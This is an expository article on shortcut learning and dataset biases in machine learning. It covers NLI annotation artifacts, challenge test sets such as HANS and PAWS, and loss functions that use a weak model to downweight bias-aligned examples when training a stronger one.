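# Using weak models to find and reduce unknown dataset biases

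## Shortcuts in training data

A supervised machine learning model learns to predict labels from labeled examples. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The correlation between a shortcut and the label in a given dataset is a dataset bias. "Bias" is used here in the statistical sense. Some dataset biases involve gender or ethnicity, but many involve only word choice or scenery. Models that rely on shortcuts can score very well on benchmarks and then fail on data from another source. Since about 2020, several research groups have tried to reduce that reliance without first identifying the shortcuts. They train a deliberately weak model, check which examples it classifies correctly and with confidence, and use the results to guide the training of a stronger model.

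Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can label most cow pictures correctly by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collected many failures of this type in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In one, a pneumonia classifier identified the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, on images where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Position and shape fit the training images equally well, so those images alone could not determine which rule the designers wanted.

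The best-studied cases in text come from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, with 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman built it for *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) by giving crowdworkers a premise and asking for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Adding a negation is a quick way to write an incorrect sentence, so "not" and "never" came to signal contradiction. Word overlap came to signal entailment because workers could quickly write a correct sentence by reusing words from the premise.

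A model that predicts entailment only by checking for shared words will often be right. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" does imply "The actor paid the judge". But as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the model will also predict entailment when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

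### Aligned and conflicting examples

Bias-aligned examples are the training examples that a shortcut classifies correctly, and bias-conflicting examples are those it classifies wrongly. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a dataset with label y as biased if a model can learn to classify some other attribute a, and knowing a leaves almost no uncertainty about y (H(y | a) ≈ 0). If water predicts "boat", a picture of a boat on water is bias-aligned, and a picture of a boat on a trailer in a car park is bias-conflicting.

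McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could fit them by adding a rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) over the n training examples. MNLI has hundreds of thousands of examples, so a few hundred conflicting pairs have little effect on this average.

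A shortcut also works on test data with the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on that data, called in-distribution accuracy, cannot expose it. Out-of-distribution accuracy is measured on test data where the shortcut is absent or misleading, so it can reveal whether a model relies on the shortcut. A third measure, worst-group accuracy, requires a group label for each test example that records the value of the shortcut feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for every combination of class label and shortcut value, and report the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

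The Waterbirds dataset has become a standard test of whether models rely on shortcuts. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% in the worst group, although it had fitted every training image, including those 56. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species labeled as waterbirds should be landbirds, so small differences between methods on Waterbirds deserve some caution.

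### Classifiers without the premise

In 2018 two groups trained an NLI classifier on the hypothesis alone, which should not be enough to predict the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple text classifier that represents a sentence by its words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, an older dataset that researchers collected in the same way as MNLI but from image captions, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9% for genres present in the training data and 52.3% for the others, against about 35% for guessing.

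Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. It beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, with accuracies of 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI. On one of the six, it also beat the best published model that used both sentences. On the remaining four datasets, it predicted the most common label.

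These scores are above chance because the wording of the hypotheses correlates with the label in these datasets. Workers wrote one hypothesis of each type for every premise, so without that correlation a classifier that doesn't see the premise would be right about a third of the time. An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, but a model can exploit the correlation without comparing them.

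Some of the excess has an innocent explanation, because a model could use general knowledge to recognise sentences that are implausible whatever the premise. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, examined this on FEVER, a dataset where a model must decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against 33.3% for guessing. To isolate the effect of world knowledge, they also trained a simpler claim-only classifier, which reached 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, so knowledge from outside the dataset explains only a small part of the excess. Phrases in the claims explain more. The probability of the "refutes" label given the phrase "did not" was 0.83 in the training set and 0.90 in the development set, so the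 same shortcut also raised scores on the standard evaluation.

A model with access to both sentences may use both even when a hypothesis-only model scores well. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that, when premises were edited, full-input models got most of the cases right that a hypothesis-only model must get wrong. Full-input models seem to use the premise but still rely partly on shortcuts in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, scored 87.6% on the easy part of MNLI and 64.1% on the hard part. The hard score is far above chance, so the model did use the premise, but it is more than 23 points below the easy score. Some of the gap may reflect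 examples that are hard for other reasons.

### When the test finds nothing

A low score on a partial-input test, which withholds part of the input, does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed data with a trivial shortcut that no such test can find. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label. Code word A in the premise means entailment when B is in the hypothesis, contradiction with F and neutral with D. The other premise words, C and E, also combine with B, D and F, and the labels are assigned so that every code word occurs with all three. If these nine combinations make up the whole dataset, a classifier that reads only one sentence can do no better than chance, while one that reads both can label every example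 correctly without understanding either sentence.

Real datasets contain milder shortcuts. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it correctly labelled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". No person would infer a contradiction from that word, but the training set includes captions of children smiling at a camera, which workers had contradicted with a sentence about a crying child.

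Word overlap is also a shortcut that neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only classifier can detect, because it exists only in the comparison between the two sentences. Dataset builders who rely on partial-input tests run into the same problem. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, were selected to defeat a set of partial-input and heuristic classifiers, but BERT with the full input still solved it easily.

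### Test sets that break a known shortcut

The alternative is to build test data on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, does this for word overlap in NLI. It has 30,000 template-generated pairs in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, but only half are entailments. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, nearly always answered "entailment". On the half where that answer is wrong, most scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

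For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues wrote a symmetric test set of 956 claim-evidence pairs. Each claim occurs once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim alone does not help predict the label. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases when word order matters. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but differ in meaning. Models for this task are usually trained on pairs of questions from Quora.

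SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset of questions about paragraphs. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added distracting sentences to the paragraphs without changing the correct answers. VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about images. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, created it by redividing an existing dataset so that the typical answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in one set and "skiing" in the other.

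| Training data | Model | Usual test | Test that breaks the shortcut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% (symmetric) | Schuster and colleagues |
| Quora pairs | BERT | over 90% | 33% (PAWS) | Zhang and colleagues |
| SQuAD | average of 16 models | 75 F1 | 36 F1 (distracting sentences) | Jia and Liang |
| VQA v2, or its VQA-CP division | MCB, a 2016 competition winner | 59.7% | 36.3% (VQA-CP) | Agrawal and colleagues |

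(F1 measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer.)

BERT's drop on PAWS came from its training data rather than from an inability to learn word order. When Zhang and colleagues added 12,000 PAWS pairs to that data, BERT's score rose from 33% to 85% with no loss on Quora. The Quora data alone had rarely required the model to use word order.

Two image datasets let researchers set the strength of the bias. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears in a particular colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, small photographs of each kind of object usually have a particular type of image corruption. Nam and colleagues trained networks on versions where 99% of examples followed these patterns, then tested them on images without the correlation. Accuracy was 50.3% for the digits and 22.7% for the objects, compared with 96.4% and 80.0% for networks trained on unbiased versions.

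### Why treat the biases as unknown

Each of these test sets began with someone suspecting a particular shortcut, and so did the early remedies. For example, the method in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) requires a bias-only model, a hand-built detector for one known shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues' training method requires a group label on every training example.

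People seem unlikely to find every shortcut by hand. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the unintended ways to solve a dataset, because anyone who could write down every necessary test would already have a rule-based solution to the task. Reading examples one by one does not help much either, because each is correct by itself and the correlation appears only across many examples. Some shortcuts, such as the high-frequency image patterns that Geirhos and colleagues mention, are barely perceptible.

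Even visible biases take a lot of work to establish. Nam and colleagues cite image classifiers that favour texture over shape, a bias that took a careful study with specially synthesised pictures to discover. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) add that the search may require private details of how annotators worked. The work must also be repeated for every new dataset.

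Deleting the examples that a known shortcut solves does not fix the problem, because it can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of the word "no". Deleting every contradiction that contains it would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment pairs, making it a shortcut to those labels. Deletion also removes real inferences that a model needs, such as that a dog is an animal.

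A bias is unknown when nobody has described it before training. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) use a stricter wording in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, where a bias is unknown if its description is too imprecise to identify the affected examples. Utama and colleagues, Sanh and colleagues, and Nam and colleagues all proposed in 2020 to find such biases with a weak model. Sanh and colleagues limit the weak model's size, Utama and colleagues limit its training data, and Nam and colleagues amplify what a network learns early in training. If shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, a weak model will learn mostly shortcuts. The examples it gets right with high confidence are then probably bias-aligned, and its confident errors are probably bias-conflicting. A strong model trains with less weight on the probable bias-aligned examples, and only the strong model is used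 afterwards. Nobody has to name a shortcut during training, but all three groups had to measure success largely on shortcuts that people had already found, because those are the ones with test sets.

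## How a weak model's predictions change the strong model's training

The loss functions that connect a weak model to a strong one date from 2019 and 2020, when researchers built the weak model by hand to detect a shortcut they already knew about. Sanh et al. and Utama et al. kept these losses but changed the weak model to handle unknown biases. The losses are still common in work on text. *MiMu* (2025) uses three of them as baselines, and *DBR* (2025) lists the same three among earlier methods.

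### Bias-only models for known shortcuts

In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) first train a bias-only model on input that should not be enough for the task, such as the hypothesis alone. They then train the strong model on the normalised product of the two models' class probabilities, called a product of experts. Clark and colleagues proposed the same combination at about the same time. So did Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, but they trained both models together instead of freezing the bias-only model.

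A bias-only model can take any form that captures the shortcut. For VQA-CP, Clark and colleagues used a model given only the question type, such as "What color is". For HANS, they used a linear classifier with five features, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For SQuAD, they scored each sentence of the paragraph by how well its words matched the question.

| Training data and test | Input of the bias-only model | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Source |
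|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | word overlap | 62.4% | 67.9% | Clark and colleagues |
| MNLI, HANS | word overlap and syntax | 61.9% | 66.3% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| FEVER, symmetric | claim | 56.5% | 66.3% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| SNLI, hard part | hypothesis | 80.5% | 82.2% | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| SQuAD, distracting sentences | word match with the question | 42.5 F1 | 44.4 F1 | Clark and colleagues |
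| VQA-CP | question type | 39.2% | 39.9% | Clark and colleagues |

Results depend on how closely the detector matches the bias that the test targets. The distracting sentences added to SQuAD never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. When Clark and colleagues removed pronouns and numbers from their word-match score, the product of experts' F1 rose from 44.4 to 47.2.

A detector for one shortcut may also do nothing about another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only detector improved BERT's accuracy on the hard part of MNLI but slightly lowered it on HANS, to 60.4%. Multiplying in the overlap detector's predictions too raised HANS accuracy to 68.0% and kept most of the gain on the hard part of MNLI.

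He and colleagues got a different result. They report F1 for each class, which combines how many of the class's examples the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. On the part of HANS where the hypothesis reorders words from the premise, BERT's F1 for non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 79.8 with a hypothesis-only detector and to 70.9 with a hand-built overlap detector. The larger gain is hard to explain, because a hypothesis-only model never sees the premise and so cannot detect word overlap. On the other two parts of HANS, the overlap detector was clearly better (41.2 against 23.7, and 61.0 against 40.8). HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so comparisons between individual numbers are uncertain.

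Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve NLI datasets. Training with the product of experts beat ordinary training on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, and did slightly worse on the two versions of MNLI, whose biases resemble SNLI's. They tuned the weak model's influence on development data from each target dataset, so the gains could be smaller without such data.

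### The loss functions

Let b(k) be the weak model's probability for class k, p(k) the strong model's probability, and y the correct label. Logarithms are natural. The ordinary training loss on one example is −log p(y).

Example reweighting multiplies that loss by one minus the weak model's probability for the correct label:

−(1 − b(y)) · log p(y)

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise this weight to (1 − b(y))^γ and call the result debiased focal loss. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives example reweighting. With γ = 2, their model scored 69.3% on HANS, three points higher than with their product of experts.

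The product of experts computes a combined prediction q and applies the ordinary loss to it:

q(k) = b(k) p(k) / Σⱼ b(j) p(j), with loss −log q(y)

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates and normalises the logits into probabilities. Multiplying two models' probabilities is therefore the same as adding their logits. The weak model is frozen, so training updates only the strong model.

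The product loss is −log p(y) − log b(y) + log Σⱼ b(j) p(j). The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second does not depend on the strong model. The third term, which He and colleagues analyse as a regulariser, penalises the strong model for putting its probability on the same classes as the weak model. Sanh and colleagues also tried adding 0.3 times the ordinary loss to the product loss to recover some in-distribution accuracy.

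Learned-Mixin, from Clark and colleagues, lets the strong model decide for each input x how much the weak model should count:

q(k) ∝ p(k) · b(k)^g(x)

Here g(x) = softplus(w · h(x)), where h(x) is the strong model's last hidden layer, w is a learned vector, and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) keeps g positive. The method reduces to the product of experts at g = 1 and approaches ordinary training as g falls to 0. Training can therefore push g towards 0 and let the strong model learn the shortcut itself. On SQuAD, g averaged 0.13 and the score with distracting sentences did not improve. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the weak model's scaled prediction, which keeps that prediction away from uniform. The average g rose to 5.16 and the score with distracting sentences to 51.8 F1, while F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 80.6 to 75.9. On VQA-CP, where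 the plain product had barely helped, Learned-Mixin reached 48.7% without the penalty and 52.1% with it. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test sets, so the figures with the penalty are optimistic.

Confidence regularisation changes the target instead of the weight. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, first give a copy of the strong model ordinary training. This copy, the teacher, assigns probability t(k) to class k. They flatten its predictions according to the weak model's success and train the strong model to match the result:

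s(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − b(y)), with loss −Σₖ s(k) log p(k)

The target is almost uniform when b(y) is close to 1, which trains the strong model to make low-confidence predictions, and is the teacher's own prediction when b(y) is close to 0. Every example keeps its full weight, which helps in-distribution accuracy. With an overlap detector, this method raised BERT from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and left MNLI accuracy unchanged. The product of experts reached 69.2% but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Training on the teacher's unmodified predictions already gave 64.4% on HANS, so part of the gain does not come from the weak model.

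Confidence regularisation, the gentler method, also removes less of the shortcut when the bias is strong. On PAWS, BERT trained on Quora pairs correctly classified 96.9% of the paraphrases and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. The product of experts changed these figures to 71.0% and 49.9%, and confidence regularisation changed them to 91.0% and 19.8%. Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly, so most of the flattened targets were close to uniform and contained little information.

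### One example under each loss

Suppose there are three classes, the weak model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the strong model has not yet learned anything and predicts ⅓ for each. The example is probably bias-aligned if class 1 is correct, and probably bias-conflicting if class 2 is correct. The table gives the loss and the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit, which measures how strongly the example pushes the strong model towards the right answer.

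| Training method | Class 1 correct: loss | Class 1 correct: gradient | Class 2 correct: loss | Class 2 correct: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Example reweighting | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Product of experts | 0.105 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

In the product-of-experts rows, multiplying the weak prediction by a uniform one leaves the weak prediction unchanged, so q = (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The loss is −log 0.90 = 0.105 in the first case and −log 0.05 = 3.00 in the second, and the gradient sizes are 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Example reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss and gradient by 0.10 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

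Both methods greatly reduce the influence of the bias-aligned example. Reweighting leaves the bias-conflicting example slightly below its ordinary influence, because the weight 1 − b(y) can never exceed 1, while the product of experts raises that example's gradient by about 40%. (Comparing the losses would exaggerate this difference, because they include the constant −log b(y).) The product of experts also acts mainly on the class that the weak model wrongly preferred, lowering the logit of that class, class 1, with a gradient of size 0.90 and the logit of class 3 with one of size 0.05, whereas reweighting lowers both with gradients of size 0.32.

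In confidence regularisation, the training target depends on the teacher's prediction. If the teacher assigns the correct class a probability of 0.90 in both cases, the target for that class is 0.40 when class 1 is correct and 0.89 when class 2 is correct.

Reweighting uses only the weak model's probability for the correct label. Clark and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring the other labels' probabilities by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually ruled out one of the three labels. The weak model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so reweighting gave nearly all examples the same weight. It scored 70.4% on test data where the token was random, barely above the 68.1% of ordinary training. The product of experts, which uses the probabilities of all three labels, scored 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the bias.

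### Confident and right, unsure, confident and wrong

Sanh and colleagues analyse the product of experts in a two-class problem, where each model has a single logit. For a positive example with weak logit w and strong logit m, the loss is log(1 + e^−(m+w)) and the gradient on m has size 1 / (1 + e^(m+w)). A correct weak model (w > 0) therefore lowers the value of m at which the strong model largely stops learning from the example, and an incorrect one (w < 0) raises it.

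When the weak model is confident and right, w is large and the gradient is close to zero from the start, so the example barely changes the strong model. With w = 5 and an untrained strong model (m = 0), the gradient is 0.007, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training. When the weak model is unsure, w is near 0 and the example has about the same effect as in ordinary training.

When the weak model is confident and wrong, the strong model keeps learning from the example long after ordinary training would have stopped, because it has to become confident enough to outweigh the weak model's error. With w = −5, the gradient is still 0.5 when the strong model reaches m = 5, where it is more than 99% sure of the right answer. In the three-class example, if class 2 is correct and the strong model already gives it a probability of 0.90, the gradient is 0.51 with the product of experts and 0.10 with ordinary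 training.

Sanh and colleagues checked that MNLI contains many examples of all three kinds for their weak model. The confident errors matter most, because only they give the strong model evidence that the shortcut can fail. In the extreme case that He and colleagues describe, the shortcut works on every training example and the weak model has learned it perfectly. The strong model's gradient is then zero everywhere, so it learns nothing, and the only remedy is more data.

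The strong model also loses in-distribution accuracy mainly on the examples that the weak model confidently gets right. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama et al.) found that most of the MNLI accuracy lost by its product-of-experts model was on examples the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back into the combination at test time restored MNLI accuracy, but accuracy on HANS fell back to its original poor level. The strong model had never properly learned to solve the easy examples without the bias.

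### Where training settles

The gradients from individual examples add up over a dataset. Suppose 100 examples share a shortcut feature, and the weak model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for each of them. These probabilities exactly match the class frequencies, so 90 examples belong to class 1 and five to each of the other two classes. If nothing else distinguishes the examples, an ideal strong model would give all three classes equal probability, because the shortcut should not influence it.

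| Training method | Strong model's final prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) |
| Example reweighting, 1 − b(y) | (0.49, 0.26, 0.26) |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | (0.09, 0.45, 0.45) |
| Deleting what the weak model gets right | (0, 0.50, 0.50) |
| Inverse weights, 1/b(y) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Product of experts | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

With the product of experts, each of the 90 class 1 examples pushes the class 1 logit up by 0.10, and each of the other ten pushes it down by 0.90. Both totals are 9, so they cancel. Example reweighting removes only part of the preference for class 1. Focal loss with γ = 2 overcorrects, and deletion overcorrects the most.

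Deletion overshoots in practice. He et al. deleted the MNLI examples that their overlap detector got right and trained BERT on the rest. Its F1 for entailment on HANS fell from about 67 to 10 or less, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. BERT trained with focal loss (γ = 2) still recognised 85% to 94% of the entailed pairs, depending on the part of HANS. Focal loss probably avoids the overshoot because overlap detectors are rarely very confident on MNLI. Utama et al.'s detector gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI examples, compared with 53% of Quora examples.

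Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the general rule for the last two rows of the table. With inverse weights or the product of experts, the best possible strong model's output is proportional to P(Y | X) / b, the true label probabilities divided by the weak model's output. Learned-Mixin has no such guarantee, because its exponent g is free to change. Dividing by b removes exactly the shortcut only if the weak model's probabilities are accurate, meaning well calibrated.

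### Why dividing out the weak model can leave the task

Split the input X into shortcut features S and task features T, and assume that S and T are independent given the label Y. Among contradictions, for instance, the presence of "not" in the hypothesis would then carry no information about the rest of the evidence. Clark and colleagues use this assumption to justify the product of experts, and the derivation takes three steps:

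P(Y | S, T) ∝ P(S, T | Y) · P(Y), by Bayes' rule

= P(S | Y) · P(T | Y) · P(Y), by independence given the label

∝ P(Y | S) · P(Y | T) / P(Y), by Bayes' rule applied to each factor

If the weak model has learned P(Y | S), the strong model must learn P(Y | T) / P(Y) for the product to match the training data. When all classes are equally common, this is P(Y | T), the prediction from the task features alone. The method doesn't require separating S from T in the input, which is usually impossible with text because the words that form the shortcut also carry the meaning.

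He et al. explain why P(Y | T), the probability of a label given the task features, is the right target for new data. They assume that the way labels produce task features, P(T | Y), stays the same across data sources, while the link between the shortcut and the label, P(Y | S), changes.

Clark and colleagues ignored the factor P(Y) in 2019 because the MNLI classes are balanced and they wanted to remove the preference for typical answers in VQA-CP anyway. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) adds log P(Y) back as a separate term, because otherwise both models would learn the class frequencies and the combination would count them twice. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also corrects the logits during training, and proves that minimising its loss is equivalent to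 maximising accuracy averaged equally over groups.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation is easiest to check with odds, because the odds from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose entailment and contradiction are equally common. In one sentence pair, the word "not" favours contradiction by 9 to 1, the meanings of the other words favour entailment by 4 to 1, and the word order favours entailment by 2 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 8 for contradiction, although the correct label is entailment. A weak model that has learned only the "not" shortcut outputs 9 to 1 for contradiction. Dividing out those odds leaves the strong model at 8 to 1 for entailment, a probability of 0.89.

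Independence fails if the shortcut and the task features share information. The word "not" predicts contradiction partly because of how annotators worked and partly because it negates a sentence. In the extreme case, S and T are the same clue, and each gives odds of 9 to 1. Together they still give 9 to 1, rather than the 81 to 1 that independence would imply. Dividing out the weak model's odds then leaves even odds, so the strong model learns to ignore a clue it should use.

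The strong model may also be able to tell when the shortcut is reliable. Clark and colleagues modified MNLI to create this situation in 2019. In 80% of the examples, they put a token at the start of the hypothesis that matched the label 90% of the time, and marked the end with "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the end mark was "1". The bias-only model read only the first token, so its confidence in the indicated label was roughly 0.79 in both groups. Where the mark is "1", the indicated label should get a probability of ⅓. The product of the two models' predictions can match the training data there only if the strong model cancels the weak model's confidence. That by itself would push the strong model's probability for the indicated label down to about 0.06. In the experiment, the strong model gave that label 22.5% on average, so it had learned to avoid it.

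Learned-Mixin worked well in this case. Its exponent g went to zero for examples marked "1" and averaged 1.91 for the others, and the indicated label got 34.5%. Accuracy on test data with a random first token was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the product of experts and 63.2% for ordinary training.

A different failure occurs when the weak model has learned part of the task. If the weak model in the sentence-pair example has also learned the word meanings, its odds are 9 to 4 for contradiction. Dividing out those odds leaves the strong model with only the word order, and its probability for entailment drops from 0.89 to 0.67. On another pair, the word order might favour contradiction by 2 to 1 while the word meanings favour entailment by 4 to 1. The correct answer is entailment, but the strong model will predict contradiction because it never learned the word meanings. If the weak model has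 learned the whole task, the strong model gives even odds on every example.

He and colleagues ran into this with a bag-of-words detector, which sees all the words of both sentences but not their order. It reached 81.2% on SNLI, far above the 61.8% of their hypothesis-only detector, so it had probably learned much more than shortcuts. The strong models trained with it lost accuracy on the SNLI test set:

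| Strong model | Ordinary training | With the hypothesis-only detector | With the bag-of-words detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order | 85.3% | 83.9% | 62.6% |
| ESIM, a recurrent network | 88.0% | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 89.8% | 84.7% |

This training hurt Decomposable Attention because it compares individual words and can learn little that a bag-of-words model cannot. BERT had more left to learn from word order and its pretraining. The damage therefore depends on both the weak and the strong model, so the same weak model can be safe to use with one strong model and badly damage another.

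This risk is greater with unknown biases because nobody restricts the weak model's input to a known shortcut. In their 2020 experiments, Clark and colleagues trained smaller general-purpose networks on the full input, froze them and used them in place of bias-only models. The smaller networks had at most half the parameters of the strong models but were still good at the tasks. The strong models always performed poorly, sometimes close to random guessing. Clark and colleagues attribute this poor performance to the smaller networks having learned "far more than just the bias".

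## The case for a smaller model as detector

The smaller networks that Clark and colleagues froze had learned too much of the task. A much smaller network might avoid that problem. Deciding whether one sentence implies another takes a certain amount of computation, and a network too small to do that computation can't learn the task however long it trains. If such a network confidently classifies an example correctly, it has probably used a shortcut.

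Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) make the most general form of this argument in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. Evolution took millions of years to produce brains that recognise objects, and engineers worked on the same problem for decades, so it is unlikely to have a trivial solution that everyone missed. When a very simple model seems to solve it, the solution is probably too good to be true and will fail on data from elsewhere. Their historical example is the Perceptron, a one-layer network that people once hoped would master computer vision. Dagaev and colleagues think Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, is a mistake for hard problems.

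The argument also depends on harmful shortcuts being simple, since a small network can't detect complicated ones. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed, but they argue that most of the dataset biases researchers have described are simple, and that complex ones should do less harm because models are less prone to fit them. If they are right, it matters little that the detector misses complex biases.

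The argument still has a gap, because a hard task can have easy parts. For example, a model can learn without looking at the picture that the answer to a "How many" question is a number. A small network may therefore be right for good reasons on some examples, and finding out how often requires experiments.

### Planted shortcuts in photographs

Dagaev and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 45 possible pairs of classes, they planted a shortcut in 30% of the training images and trained networks to tell the two classes apart. One shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second was a faint noise pattern over the whole image, different for each class.

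Dagaev and colleagues used a weak model with a single four-channel convolutional layer followed by a classification layer. It had no nonlinear function between the two, so its logits were weighted sums of pixel values. Such a model can detect a red line in a fixed place but is not much use for recognising frogs in any position. The strong models were ResNet-56 and VGG-11, which are much deeper. The researchers trained both with example reweighting and rescaled the example weights to add up to one in each batch.

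The first test was whether an image's weight revealed if the image contained the shortcut. A simple classifier that saw only the weight was right 91.5% of the time for the coloured line and 90.4% for the noise. When the weights came from a second copy of the strong model instead, the classifier was right 70.0% of the time in both cases, the same as always answering "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none. The strong model's confidence was useless for this purpose, probably because it could learn the images with and without the shortcut equally well.

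After ordinary training, the strong models did very well on test images where the shortcut agreed with the class and badly where it pointed to the other class. Reweighting with the small network made accuracy similarly high on both kinds of image and on images without a shortcut. Weights from the large network helped less on the misleading images and reduced accuracy on the other two kinds below that of ordinary training. Reweighting helped less for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that the small network had learned some of the real difference between those classes.

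This is good evidence that small size can make a detector selective, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters chose shortcuts that a linear model can detect and left most of the training images without them, so the strong model had plenty of clean images to learn from once the others lost their influence. A dataset written by crowdworkers may not meet either condition.

### A four-million-parameter BERT

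Sanh and colleagues tried a small detector on text, with TinyBERT (two layers, 4 million parameters) as the weak model and BERT-base (110 million parameters) as the strong one. They trained both pretrained models on all of MNLI. TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for BERT-base.

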